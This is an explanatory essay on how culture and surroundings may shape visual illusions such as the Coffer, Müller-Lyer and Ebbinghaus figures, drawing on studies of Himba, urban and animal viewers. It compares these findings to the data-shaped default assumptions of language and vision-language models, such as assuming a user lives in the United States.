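# Cultural differences in human perception and the data-shaped priors of AI models

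## Why unclear input needs prior assumptions, in people and in models

The Coffer illusion, devised by the vision scientist Anthony Norcia, is a flat pattern of light and dark lines that a viewer can see as rows of rectangles or as 16 circles. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports that 97% of participants from the United States and Britain saw only rectangles or saw rectangles first, while 96% of Himba participants from traditional villages in Namibia saw only circles or saw circles first.

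Some researchers trace differences like this one to the surroundings people grew up in. Others think the best-known illusions are built into human vision. A related question arises for AI models, which learn from large amounts of text and images. If someone asks a chatbot for the emergency phone number without naming a country, it will often give one country's number anyway.

The lines of the Coffer pattern fit both readings, so measuring them more closely would not help a viewer choose. Such an input is underdetermined, meaning that it cannot settle the answer without a prior, which is what a person or model treats as likely before taking the present input into account. In *Coffer Illusion*, Norcia attributes the common reading to "a very strong prior" for seeing coffers, which are decorative sunken panels with closed edges. This prior competes with cues that would separate the circles from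 the background. He presents this as his interpretation of what first-time viewers tell him.

Everyday vision has the same problem, though people rarely notice. *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference* (Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille, 2004) explains that a strongly curved cylinder seen from a high angle, a flatter one seen from a low angle and a hollow one seen from another viewpoint can all cast the same image on the retina. The nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz concluded that the visual system must draw on knowledge of the world to choose among such possibilities. He called this automatic process, which happens without the viewer's awareness, unconscious inference.

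### Weighing a prior against evidence

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the arithmetic for combining a prior with evidence. For two competing readings the easiest version uses odds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) sets it out. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one reading predicts the evidence than the other does:

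p(rectangles | image) / p(circles | image) = (p(rectangles) / p(circles)) × (p(image | rectangles) / p(image | circles))

The upright bar means "given". Suppose that a viewer starts with odds of 9 to 1 for rectangles, perhaps from long experience with doors and drawers, and that the lines are three times as likely if the shapes are circles as if they are rectangles. The likelihood ratio for rectangles is then 1/3, and 9 × 1/3 = 3. The viewer ends with odds of 3 to 1 for rectangles, a probability of 75%, even though the lines were evidence for circles.

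A viewer with the opposite prior, 9 to 1 for circles, looks at the same picture. The prior odds for rectangles are now 1/9, so the updated odds are 1/9 × 1/3 = 1/27, a probability of 1 in 28, or just under 4%. Both viewers give the lines the same weight as evidence, and both apply the rule correctly.

A difference in reports does not by itself show that two groups have different priors. A third viewer might start with even odds and take the lines to favour rectangles by 3 to 1. This viewer ends at 75%, as the first viewer did, but the cause is how they weigh the lines. An experimenter could not tell the two apart by showing one picture once, but could do so by making the picture fainter, so that it carries less and less evidence. The first viewer would move up towards 90% for rectangles and the third down towards 50%.

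Perception also has to turn probabilities into a single percept, since nobody sees a pattern as 75% rectangles. Kersten and colleagues describe an "ideal observer", a theoretical viewer that makes the best possible use of the prior and the image. In its simplest form, it picks the most probable reading, so if rectangles have a probability of 75%, it always sees rectangles. A fuller version also considers how bad each kind of error would be, so its best choice can change with the task. Both versions do best on average but still get some images wrong, and Kersten and colleagues remark that in this sense the ideal observer may "see" illusions.

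### Illusions, bistable images and what a report can show

An illusion, in the strict sense, is a figure that reliably looks different from what measurement shows. In the Müller-Lyer figure, the standard example, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the fins at their ends. A bistable image has two incompatible readings, which people usually see one at a time, and measurement cannot settle which is correct. In the duck-rabbit, a drawing from the 1890s, the duck's beak doubles as the rabbit's ears.

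Despite its name, the Coffer illusion is mostly an ambiguous figure, like the duck-rabbit. The page contains both circles and rectangles, so a person who reports circles is not mistaken. (The impression of depth is a true illusion, because the page is flat.) A person who reports that the Müller-Lyer lines differ in length, however, is mistaken. A weaker influence from the prior is also enough in the Coffer case, because it only has to tip a choice between two readings that the picture supports. In the Müller-Lyer case, the prior would have to distort a length estimate despite accurate information in the picture. A large cultural difference on ambiguous figures is therefore weak evidence for a large difference on illusions like the Müller-Lyer.

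Experimenters record what people report, which depends on more than how the pattern looks to them. Two people may see the pattern differently or attend to different parts of it. It may also look the same to both, but they may differ in which shape they think is worth mentioning or in how they understand the question. A report of "circles first" could come from any of these differences.

The same separation matters for a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in text. Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, showed the duck-rabbit to five models of the open LLaVA family. They first drew a red circle on the picture, which is roughly equivalent to directing a person's gaze. A circle near the beak raised the probability of duck answers, and one near the rabbit's mouth raised that of rabbit answers. Then they used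 the unmarked picture and added a hint to the question. The hint "It's Easter" shifted the answers towards the rabbit, as earlier work had found with people.

Both cues changed the report, but by different routes. Takatsuki and colleagues traced the hint's effect inside the models by swapping out the internal signals that text positions use to look up parts of the image. Those signals accounted for only about 3% of the effect. Most of it came through text processing, so the hint seems to have changed the answer without much changing what the model took from the picture. When the picture plainly showed one animal, a hint at the other had almost no effect. Takatsuki and colleagues also warn against treating similar reports as a sign of similar experience.

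### Where a prior can enter a model

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. Before anyone types a question, its developers have made choices that favour some answers over others.

The first source of a model's prior assumptions is its architecture, the network's wiring plan. Every architecture makes some patterns easier to learn than others, which researchers call an inductive bias. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes inductive biases, from a Bayesian point of view, as the assumptions made about a function before any observations. Architecture contains no information about countries, so it is unlikely to be the reason a model gives an American emergency number. It is more likely to affect how a vision system groups edges into shapes. Nor does architecture alone determine a model's priors. In *Modeling rapid language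 learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023), researchers used training to give ordinary networks a prior they had chosen, and those networks could then learn from few examples.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict its corpus, the text or images its developers have collected. The model tends to assign a higher probability to whatever is common in the corpus. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, searched large web corpora for currency codes and found 113 million hits for "USD", about double the total for all the other currencies in their test. Given a picture of something for sale and no clue about the user, the models they tested overwhelmingly named prices in dollars. However, corpus counts only roughly predict what models will do. Metric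 and imperial terms for size were about equally common, and imperial terms for speed were much more common than metric ones, but the models leaned toward metric units overall.

In post-training, developers use examples, preferences or rewards to shape how the model answers. This can make some of the answers it could already give after pretraining more likely and others less likely. The prompt comes last and includes the user's question, its language, the conversation so far and often instructions from the company running the service. These instructions are part of the model's input, but to a user who cannot see them they look like part of its prior.

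Vision-language models can have priors in more than one component. In the LLaVA family, a vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a connecting layer called a projector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. The encoder and the language model were pretrained separately, so an odd answer about a picture may come from what the encoder learned about images or from what the language model learned about the words people use for them.

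### Questions that leave out the country

Text can be as ambiguous as a picture. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from questions such as which electric plug households use or what the national emergency number is. The questions don't name a country, but each has a definite answer once the country is known.

Miao and colleagues write down how a model should ideally treat such a question. In their version the unknown is the user's cultural background, for which they let the country stand in:

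p(answer | prompt) = the sum, over all countries, of p(answer | country, prompt) × p(country | prompt)

The first factor is knowledge of how likely an answer is for a given country. The second is an assumption about which country the question concerns. A model can have excellent knowledge and still answer badly because this assumption is wrong.

Suppose a model that knows every country's supply voltage is asked, "What voltage is the wall socket?" It assigns a 60% probability to the socket being in the United States (120 volts), 35% to a country that uses 230 volts and 5% to Japan (100 volts). The sum over countries then gives 60% for 120 volts, 35% for 230 and 5% for 100.

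The answer a user sees also depends on how the software chooses from the model's probabilities. If it draws answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, 120 volts comes up six times in ten, but if it always gives the most likely answer, 120 volts comes up every time. Developers control this with a setting called temperature, and at zero the model always takes the most likely next piece of text. Researchers often choose zero so that others can repeat their results, as Miao and colleagues did. But the output is then the same whether the model gives 120 volts a probability of 60% or 99%. A user in Germany gets the wrong voltage every time in either case, and a researcher who sees only the answers cannot tell how strongly the model favors 120 volts.

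The most likely answer can also differ from the answer for the most likely country. If the model assigns a probability of 40% to the United States and 20% each to Germany, France and India, the United States is the most likely country. But the other three all use 230 volts, so 230 volts is the most likely answer, at 60%.

Shared answers also make it harder to infer which country a model has assumed. A model that replies "911" to a question in Spanish may be assuming Mexico or the United States, since the number is right for both. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore subtract the rate at which American answers would appear by coincidence before they report a lean towards the United States. A model may also avoid choosing a country by listing several countries' answers or asking where the user lives. That is probably the better reply to the voltage question, since a wrong guess could ruin an appliance.

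### "Prior" as a description of behaviour

A brain or a language model can have a prior, in the sense used here, without computing Bayes' rule. Saying that a viewer has a prior for rectangles means that the viewer's reports match what we would expect from someone who started out favouring rectangles. Cognitive scientists have long used Bayesian models in this way, and *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) describes these scientists as declaring their models independent of the implementation in the brain. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies the same approach to artificial networks, whose behaviour can be analysed in Bayesian terms even when nothing in them is explicitly probabilistic.

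The evidence also fits the modest reading for language models. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether models' stated probabilities are consistent with each other. A model that gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative is inconsistent, because a bettor could sell it both bets for 1.10 and never pay out more than 1.00. They also gave models a prior and a series of observations and compared the results with the correct ones. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when they updated on new evidence, but did far better once they could reason at length and run code. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) recounts a similar result from 2024. A Bayesian's forecast should not be expected to drift in any direction before new evidence arrives, and language models failed that test on several simple tasks.

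*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families, all before any post-training, and found that the larger and more capable ones assigned probabilities more coherently. But Filbry and colleagues supplied the starting probabilities in their updating tests, which a user asking about a wall socket does not do. A model could therefore apply Bayes' theorem correctly and still start from the assumption that every user lives in the United States.

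We also cannot assume that a model has a single prior about its users. When Miao and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-32B, a Chinese vision-language model, to guess the country of a user who had given no clue, it named the United States 94% of the time. Yet the models in the study mostly chose metric units. By the calculation above, Qwen would use Fahrenheit and miles if it carried its guess about the country into its other answers. The country guess and the choice of units came from two differently worded tasks, and each task elicited a different default.

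## The view that surroundings teach people what to see

One explanation for why a viewer expects rectangles is that they learned to from their surroundings. Someone who grows up among doors, tables and street corners sees right angles all day, and in time their visual system treats them as likely even when a picture is unclear.

Soon after the Müller-Lyer illusion was introduced, the British anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers did the first fieldwork on it in the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea, and published his results in 1901. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, liken his instrument to a box with a sliding lid, which people moved until the two lines looked equal. Every Murray Islander he tested set the lines to unequal lengths, so all of them experienced the illusion, but Rivers judged it "distinctly less marked" than in English adults.

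Rivers also used the horizontal-vertical illusion, in which an upright line looks longer than a flat line of the same length. According to *Cross‐cultural differences in object recognition*, his participants from India and the Torres Strait were more susceptible to this illusion than the English, the reverse of the Müller-Lyer result. Confusion about the test cannot easily explain this reversal, because it should have affected both illusions in much the same way. But Rivers also found that the forest-dwelling Urális and Sholagas in India showed a stronger Müller-Lyer illusion than the English. He worried about translation and suspected that people were approaching the task differently rather than seeing differently.

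### A survey of 16 groups

Six decades later, the evidence was still largely anecdotal, according to Segall, Campbell and Herskovits in *The Influence of Culture on Visual Perception* (1966). They organised a joint effort to collect evidence systematically, using materials based on five geometric illusions, and published the first results in 1963. Nearly 2,000 people in 16 groups took part.

The Müller-Lyer test had 12 drawings, each with two lines to compare. One line had arrowheads at its ends, with fins that fold back along the line, and the other had arrow tails, with fins that spread away from it. The line with tails looks longer to people who experience the illusion, so they still choose it when the other line is somewhat longer.

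Because the lengths varied from drawing to drawing, Segall and colleagues could estimate a group's point of subjective equality, the difference in length at which people choose each line equally often. If a group splits evenly when the arrowhead line is 10% longer, the size of the illusion for that group is 10%. A group that doesn't experience the illusion splits evenly when the lines are equal.

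The illusion was strongest among students in Evanston, Illinois, who saw the two lines as equal only when the arrowhead line was about a fifth longer. The San, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, seemed not to see the illusion, and the other groups fell in between. *Current Perspectives on Cognitive Diversity* still presents the result as a particularly impressive example of how culture can affect perception.

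Evanston and the Kalahari differ in a great many ways besides their buildings, including schooling, pictures and practice at taking tests. The survey could show that groups differed, but it needed a theory to say why. (Amir and Firestone reject the theory and also dispute how Segall and colleagues handled their data.)

### Near corners and far corners

The psychologist Richard Gregory gave the best-known account of how buildings could produce the illusion. The line with arrowheads resembles the outside corner of a building, where the vertical edge is nearest the viewer and the walls slant away. The line with arrow tails resembles the inside corner of a room, where the edge is farthest from the viewer and the walls come forward.

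To judge how long an edge is, the visual system has to allow for how far away it is:

length ≈ visual angle × distance

The two lines in the Müller-Lyer figure have the same visual angle, meaning that their images at the eye are the same size. If the visual system treats one line as a corner 5 metres away and the other as a corner 6 metres away, it will make the farther one look a fifth longer. This correction works in a real room, because a distant edge that has the same visual angle as a nearby one really is taller. On a flat page, it makes two equal lines look unequal.

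The correction only starts if the viewer takes slanting lines for right-angled corners in depth, which on this view people learn to do from their surroundings. Segall and colleagues proposed the carpentered-world hypothesis, that growing up among right angles and straight edges produces or strengthens certain illusions. A child in a rectangular house learns thousands of times over that lines meeting in this way belong to a corner, while a child among round huts gets much less of that practice. The second child will have a weaker illusion if practice only strengthens it, as Rivers's islanders did, and will never develop the illusion if practice is what produces it.

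Another early study used a flat trapezoid made to look like a window. It turns steadily on its axis, but many viewers see it swing back and forth, apparently because they take it for a rectangular window at an angle. Gordon Allport and Thomas Pettigrew found that rural South Africans were less susceptible to this effect than urban ones.

"Culture" may be a misleading word for what the theory describes. Cognition and Culture's *Culture and Perception, part II* points out that the Müller-Lyer results support only the less controversial idea that "what you see influences what you perceive", not a link between vision and symbols or beliefs. The theory predicts that a San child who grew up in an Evanston house would see the illusion as strongly as the neighbours do.

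### The case against studying only Americans

In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan used the survey in an argument about all of psychology. They observed that most participants in psychology studies came from societies that are Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, or WEIRD, yet researchers routinely wrote about "people" in general. The American students in the survey were at the far end of the range, which made them about the worst choice to represent humanity. This was true even for judging the length of a line, which is so basic that findings about it should be among the most likely to hold for everyone.

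Henrich and colleagues went further and suggested that the illusion may be a "culturally evolved byproduct". In the sociologist Lisa Wade's summary of their argument, a person's visual system adapts during development to recurring features of their surroundings.

The warning about samples and the claim about byproducts need different evidence. The warning requires only that groups differ, for whatever reason. It would still be justified if carpentry were irrelevant, and even if the Müller-Lyer result were wrong, as long as other differences between groups were real. The claim about byproducts requires that the illusion would not exist without experience peculiar to some societies, and finding a weaker illusion in a village is not enough to establish that.

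### Circles first, rectangles first

*Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, by a team including Ivan Kroupin and Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics, revisits the question using the Coffer pattern. The main contrast is nearly total, with people in Britain and the United States mostly seeing rectangles and people in the Himba villages mostly seeing circles. The researchers suggest that exposure to right angles causes the difference, and they extend the concern about urban samples to caged animals and machines trained on urban images.

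After each first answer they asked whether the participant could see any other shapes. blue News' *What you see reveals where you come from* (2025) has the breakdown, which includes people from a Namibian town:

| Group | Only rectangles | Rectangles, then circles | Circles, then rectangles | Only circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and the United States | 81% | about 17% | 3% | 0% |
| Namibian town | about 1% | 13% | 67% | 19% |
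| Himba villages | under 2% | under 3% | 48% | 48% |

(The 1% for the town is what the other three figures leave over.)

About half of the villagers found the rectangles when asked. Four in five British and American participants never found the circles, even after being asked the same question. If either group has a prior strong enough to keep people from seeing the other shape, it is the urban British and American group.

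The townspeople fall in between, but much closer to the villagers. 86% of them saw circles first, compared with 96% in the villages. The share who saw only circles differed more, at 19% in the town and 48% in the villages. Townspeople were therefore much more likely to see the rectangles at some point, but only slightly more likely to see them first. One village woman who reported circles also said that she saw "houses" in the picture, and traditional Himba huts are round.

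The size of the gap is uncertain because the team showed the pattern to different groups by different methods, and a change in its size or sharpness might affect which shapes stand out. This would not explain the difference between town and village well if both Namibian groups saw the pattern in the same way, but that difference is also the smaller one.

Attention is another possible cause. Amir, in Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*, says that upbringing may guide attention and memory, which in turn affect what people report seeing. If the urban participants had merely started by looking at the wrong part of the pattern, more of them should have seen the circles when asked the follow-up question, "anything else?" But that question is a weak hint, and the experiment did not test how many would have seen circles if someone had traced one with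 a finger. It also did not separate the effect of buildings from that of the other differences between a Himba village and London.

### More figures, and the trouble with pictures

A single ambiguous pattern is not enough to support a general theory of vision, so Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested others in *Beyond Muller-Lyer*. They compared an urban British and American sample with people in a developing Namibian town and in rural villages. They say their set of illusions more than doubles the number of tests in this literature.

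One was the café wall illusion, in which rows of dark and light tiles, each row slightly offset from the next, make parallel lines look tilted. Another was curvature blindness, in which some identical wavy lines look like zigzags, depending on how their shading changes along the curve. The team also used figures that test amodal completion, the tendency to see a partly hidden shape as whole, continuing behind whatever covers it. Textbooks treat this tendency as a basic rule of vision.

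*Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception* reports that rural Namibians often failed to see effects that were obvious to British and American participants, and that the reverse also happened. This makes the results hard to explain by villagers' unfamiliarity with tests alone. The Coffer pattern has two acceptable readings, but the café wall is an illusion in the strict sense, so a difference between groups there is more than a choice between such readings.

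Kroupin and colleagues present this work as a reply to Amir and Firestone, but their conclusion falls short of saying that culture creates the classic illusions. They grant that some earlier tests found limited effects or had weak methods, and they call the division between universal and culturally constructed vision "a wide-open area of research".

All these tests use pictures, a feature unrelated to carpentry. In *Cultural Differences in Perceptual Reorganization in US and Pirahã Adults*, Yoon, Witthoft and colleagues (2014) studied photographs reduced to pure black and white. Such an image often looks like meaningless blotches until the viewer sees the original photograph, after which American adults automatically recognise the object in the blotches. Young children often do not, and neither did many of the adults tested among the Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people with little exposure to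 modern visual media. Surroundings affected what people saw here too, but probably through their experience with images.

### Circles of different sizes

The most detailed evidence on the Himba comes from the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller when large circles surround it and larger when small ones do. Gregory's mechanism cannot apply because the figure has no corners, but people's judgments of the circle's size can still be checked against its actual size.

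de Fockert, Davidoff and colleagues (2007), in *More Accurate Size Contrast Judgments in the Ebbinghaus Illusion*, tested eight Himba adults and eight English ones. Each card showed two such arrangements, and the participant pointed to the larger of the two central circles. For the English, a 19 mm circle among small ones looked equal to a 20.06 mm circle among large ones, an illusion of about 5.6%. For the Himba the matching circle was 19.30 mm, an illusion of about 1.6%. Leaving out the cards with no right answer, the Himba were correct 96% of the time and the English 83%.

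This result is more credible because the group with no formal schooling did better, and people who misunderstand a task or guess usually make more mistakes. All but one of the participants passed a practice round with plain circles at the first attempt. De Fockert and colleagues admit that the Himba could have been judging something else, such as the distance between the two circles, but regard that as another form of close attention to detail.

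De Fockert and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that Himba speakers might lump circles and diamonds together because their language has no words for geometric shapes. If so, replacing the surrounding circles with diamonds should have weakened the illusion less for the Himba than for the English, but the effect was about the same in both groups. The researchers concluded that the Himba concentrate on local detail, perhaps because herders have to recognise individual cattle by their markings.

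A 2012 study by Serge Caparos and colleagues compared dozens of Himba with students in Britain and Japan. Some of the Himba lived in traditional villages and had never been to Opuwo, the only permanent town in their area. Others had visited it one to three times, and others had moved there. The Psychologist reported that the Japanese were the most sensitive to the illusion, followed by the British and then the traditional Himba. The Himba who had moved to town were as sensitive as the British. Even those who had visited only a few times paid less attention to detail than those who had never been. Opuwo is small. The University of Michigan's *The astonishing vision and focus of Namibia's nomads* gives its population as 12,000 and mentions a hospital, a couple of schools and a handful of supermarkets.

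### When the difference appears

If surroundings teach people to see this way, the difference should develop during childhood. In *The ontogeny of visual context effects*, Bremner, Doherty and colleagues (2016) tested Himba and British people from early childhood to adulthood. They measured how much each person's accuracy fell when misleading circles surrounded the targets. Among participants aged 11 and over, British accuracy fell from 93% to 47%, so the circles led them to the wrong answer more often than not. Himba accuracy fell only from 92% to 80%.

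British children showed a reliable illusion from the age of 7 or 8, while Himba children did not until 11 or 12. The Himba figure is less certain, because the team had to estimate the children's ages and the illusion fell just short of statistical significance again at 13 to 14. Across all ages, the team found no significant change among the traditional Himba. It is safer to say that the illusion grew steeply during childhood among the British and remained small among the Himba.

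Himba adults are unusually good at ignoring distractions, which could explain their accuracy even if the circles look the same to them as to other people. But this ability keeps improving past age 10 and into adulthood, so Bremner and colleagues reasoned that a gap caused by it should keep widening too. Because the gap was already stable by 9 or 10, they favour a difference in perception itself. The argument is reasonable, although the comparison at 15 to 17 involved only 20 people, too few to rule out a modest further change.

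The team then tested children and adults in Opuwo. The average illusion score was 10 points among traditional Himba, 18 in the town and 34 in Britain. Himba townspeople did not differ significantly from townspeople of other ethnic groups, so ethnicity is unlikely to explain the differences. Unlike in the 2012 study, the town adults did not reach the British level. Bremner and colleagues suspect the earlier test also measured a second effect, which depends on how close the surrounding circles are to the target.

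*Visual attention in 5-year-olds from three different cultures* reports a similar pattern elsewhere. Children adjusted a figure until two parts matched, and misleading surroundings threw their answers off by an average of 20.1% in urban Germany, 17.7% in urban Japan and 13.9% in rural Cameroon. The rural children still experienced most of the illusion that the urban children did. The figures included the Ebbinghaus illusion and two illusions of length, the Müller-Lyer and the Sander. The gap between groups did not vary significantly from one figure to another, which fits a general sensitivity to context better than a learned response to corners.

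The idea that people have a general style of seeing also has problems. *The Development of Context-Sensitive Attention in Urban and Rural Brazil* found that people in São Paulo were more easily misled by illusions than people in Amazon villages, and remembered more of the background in a recognition test. But the groups did not differ in how they described pictures or judged emotions in faces, and a person's result on one task did not consistently predict their result on another.

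### What a town might teach

Himba families were not assigned to Opuwo at random, so people who visit or move there may already have differed from those who stay away, and this could explain the difference in perception. Caparos and Boissin (2024) tested some obvious possible explanations in another group of remote Namibians. More urban participants again had a stronger Ebbinghaus illusion, and general cognitive ability, literacy and education did not account for it. All three rose with urban living, so earlier studies that ignored them risked confusing their effects with those of urban living. Other differences, such as curiosity or wealth, could still explain the result.

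A bigger difficulty is that more exposure to town life does not seem to have more effect, as it should if town life teaches people to see differently. The number of visits did not predict the effect in 2012, and Bremner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between the illusion and years spent in a town. They reply that many of the older participants had moved to town after childhood, and that surroundings may matter most during a sensitive period in childhood.

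This reply is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which adults seemed to change after a visit or two. If childhood is decisive, a brief trip in adulthood is not enough to change people, and the visitors probably differed from their neighbours before they saw Opuwo. A study that tested the same people before and after their first visit could settle this.

Researchers also disagree about which part of urban life would train perception. One theory held that collectivist societies encourage attention to context and individualist ones attention to detail. The Himba don't fit this theory well, because their society is strongly interdependent, yet they attend to detail more than the British do. Davidoff and others have suggested visual clutter, because a busy street forces people to take in many things at once. Bremner and colleagues argue for pictures and print instead, because these become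 important at about the age when the groups diverge, whereas clutter affects children from birth.

Print now looks like the weaker half of that proposal. PsyPost's *carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* reports on research in Chennai, India, that compared people who could and could not read and found that literacy did not affect how they saw illusions. People in Chennai who cannot read still live among signs, screens and photographs, so pictures may still matter. But urban exposure of any kind may be only part of the answer. *The local perceptual bias of a non-remote and educated population* describes people who have schooling and do not live in isolation, yet attend to detail first.

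## The view that the classic illusions are built into vision

Even in the most remote Himba villages, people experienced a slight Ebbinghaus illusion, as we would expect if surroundings only affect how strong an illusion is. Amir and Firestone mainly address the stronger claim by Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan that the Müller-Lyer illusion would not exist without certain surroundings. They call this the cultural byproduct hypothesis and think it is almost certainly false. In their view, the illusion comes from innate biases in visual processing that are far older than houses.

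Amir and Firestone divide the hypothesis into two main claims. The first is that the illusion arises from what a person sees during their life and would not occur without that experience. The second, which the philosopher Robert McCauley and Henrich argued in 2006, is that people who experience the illusion are exceptions in human history. The claims are separate because something can depend on experience and still be universal. Amir and Firestone's example is tooth decay, which comes from eating and so occurs in every known society.

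If perspective drawing rather than carpentry turned out to create the illusion, the carpentered-world hypothesis would be wrong, but the illusion would still be a byproduct of some cultures. Amir and Firestone therefore look for evidence against any cultural cause, not just carpentry.

Other scholars had used the same figure to argue that vision is closed to outside influence. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out in the 1980s that people who have measured the lines still see one as longer, and concluded that vision has no access to a person's beliefs. McCauley and Henrich replied that an illusion some peoples do not have is a poor basis for a theory of all human vision. But growing up among corners is a different influence from knowing the lines' lengths, and could in principle change a visual system even if beliefs cannot.

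### Guppies, birds and dogs

In 2020 Santacà and Agrillo used food rewards to train guppies to swim to the longer of two horizontal lines. They then showed the fish the Müller-Lyer figure, with two equal lines. The guppies chose the line with arrow tails, which also looks longer to people. Control tests ruled out a simple preference for one kind of line ending or for whichever figure took up more space.

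One objection is that captive animals also live among right angles. The horses in another study grew up in a barn, which has many of them. The guppies grew up in a large tank with gravel and plants, and the tank had corners but transparent walls. Amir and Firestone point out that a fish inside a tank can see only inside corners, so on Gregory's theory it could learn to see the line with tails as longer but not the line with arrowheads as shorter. Santacà and Agrillo also tested each kind of line against a plain one, and the fish showed both effects.

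Studies of capuchin monkeys, bearded dragons and several bird species have found similar results. In *The 15th Asia-Pacific Conference on Vision (APCV), 2019* (2019), Watanabe, Nakamura and Fujita report that budgerigars and pigeons experience the illusion in the same direction as humans, and that the overall length of the figures could not explain the birds' choices. In *Processing of the Müller-Lyer illusion by a Grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus)*, Pepperberg, Vicinay and Cavanagh (2008) asked Alex, a parrot that could name colours in English, which coloured line was bigger or smaller. His answers matched the human illusion in 32 of 50 tests.

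Dogs are an exception. A 2018 study did not find the illusion in British pet dogs, even though they lived in the same carpentered houses as their owners. This counts against the idea that exposure to corners is enough to produce the illusion, at least if dogs learn from what they see as people do.

The animal studies are strong evidence that a visual system can produce the illusion without human culture, but we can infer less from them about how strong the illusion should be in a person from Evanston or the Kalahari. Amir and Firestone themselves report a growing suspicion among researchers that several mechanisms produce the illusion together. People could share one of these mechanisms with guppies, and experience with corners could still strengthen the illusion.

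### What a laser scanner found in the fields

In a 2005 study, Howe and Purves examined the surroundings instead of the viewers. They photographed grass, trees and gentle slopes, with few or no human-made objects in view, and used a laser scanner to record the distance to every point in each picture. Then they searched the pictures for places that matched the lines and fins of the Müller-Lyer figure, and checked the real size of whatever produced each match. Lines with arrow tails tended to come from physically longer sources than lines with arrowheads.

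*Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?* explains that the parts of a scene that produce a line with arrowheads usually lie on a single surface, while those that produce a line with tails are less likely to. When a line's two ends lie at different distances from the viewer, the real gap between them is longer than if both were at the nearer distance.

This gives the visual system a reason to treat the two lines differently, the kind of prior used in Bayes' rule. Suppose lines of a given visual angle come from sources averaging 1.2 metres when they end in tails and 1 metre when they end in arrowheads. A visual system that uses these averages will judge lengths outdoors more accurately than one that ignores the ends, but it will also see two equal lines on a page as unequal.

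Howe and Purves then added scenes with buildings and other human-made things. These scenes were biased in the same direction as the natural ones, but no more strongly. This result counts against the weaker version of the carpentered-world hypothesis as well as the stronger one. If the bias is no stronger in streets than in fields, growing up among streets should not strengthen the illusion, at least not through this bias.

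Both sides cite the study. Henrich, Blasi and colleagues (2022), in *A Cultural Species and its Cognitive Phenotypes*, take it as a sign that people's minds calibrate themselves to the patterns around them. Amir and Firestone reply that the calibration may have happened during evolution, so that babies now inherit the result. Even if each person learns it afresh, they argue, nearly everyone can do so, because Segall's field sites had hills and grass too. The scans can't be used to tell learning from inheritance, since they measure scenes and not viewers. Amir and Firestone use the study to show that people can get the relevant information without living in a town, but they do not commit to scene statistics as the true cause of the illusion.

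### Versions without corners

The illusion also occurs in figures without corners. Müller-Lyer noticed in 1889 that curved ends work as well as straight ones. Other versions replace the central lines with dots between semicircles, or use only nine dots in three groups. According to *The Müller-Lyer Illusion in Ant Foraging*, researchers rejected Gregory's explanation because of versions with dots and squares.

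In one recent version, human faces in profile replace the fins, and the gap between two people looks different depending on whether they face toward or away from each other. People in every society see this arrangement daily. A theory based on corners must either predict that villagers who are only weakly affected by the line illusion will be unaffected by the faces, or explain why the two versions have different causes.

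A defender of the theory could answer that a habit learned from corners spreads to anything that roughly resembles one. That is plausible for the version of the illusion with nine dots, but less so for the version with noses. Still, Amir and Firestone accept that this evidence applies only to theories about straight lines and sharp angles. If some other feature of town life strengthened the illusion, it might strengthen the curved and dotted versions too.

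The illusion also occurs by touch, which is a more serious problem for Gregory's theory. In 1992, Suzuki and Arashida pressed the figure into braille paper as raised ridges and had blindfolded people trace it with an index finger. For the two central ridges to feel equally long, the one with arrowheads had to be about 1.3 times as long as the one with tails. The ratio for sight was 1.28, and the difference was not statistically significant.

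Gregory's explanation depends on the flat image that a three-dimensional corner casts on the retina. Someone tracing a raised figure with a finger gets no such image and feels only where the ridges are, so nothing about a raised arrowhead suggests that the ridge is nearer or farther away. Later work found that people with a stronger illusion by sight also tend to have a stronger one by touch, so the similar averages are less likely to be a coincidence.

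Illusions do not always affect touch as they affect sight, so an argument from touch has to be made separately for each illusion. In the Poggendorff illusion, where a slanting line seems out of line with its continuation on the other side of a bar, the average error was 1.5 millimetres by touch and 10.6 by sight. For the Zöllner illusion, in which short strokes make parallel lines look tilted, there was some evidence of the opposite effect by touch.

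This view is strongest for the Müller-Lyer figure, because people who have never seen also feel the illusion by touch. In 2002 Heller and colleagues compared blindfolded sighted people, people with low vision, people who had lost their sight as adults and people blind from birth. All four groups showed the illusion, and it was if anything stronger in those born blind, some of whom could not tell light from dark.

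### Nine children after cataract surgery

Studies of people who gain sight late can test more directly whether the illusions are built into vision. In northern India, Project Prakash offers free surgery to children whose families could not get it earlier, and some of them take part in research. Gandhi and colleagues tested nine such children in 2015. They were 8 to 16 years old, and the evidence suggested that they had been born with dense cataracts in both eyes.

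The surgeons replaced the clouded lens in one eye, and the child wore a patch over it for 48 hours. Scientific American's *Illusions in the Formerly Blind* describes the test that followed. The team showed the children several versions of the Müller-Lyer figure and of the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make two equal bars look unequal. They asked whether the lines were the same length and, if not, which was longest. Every child saw the Müller-Lyer illusion in every version, and the children were also susceptible to the Ponzo illusion.

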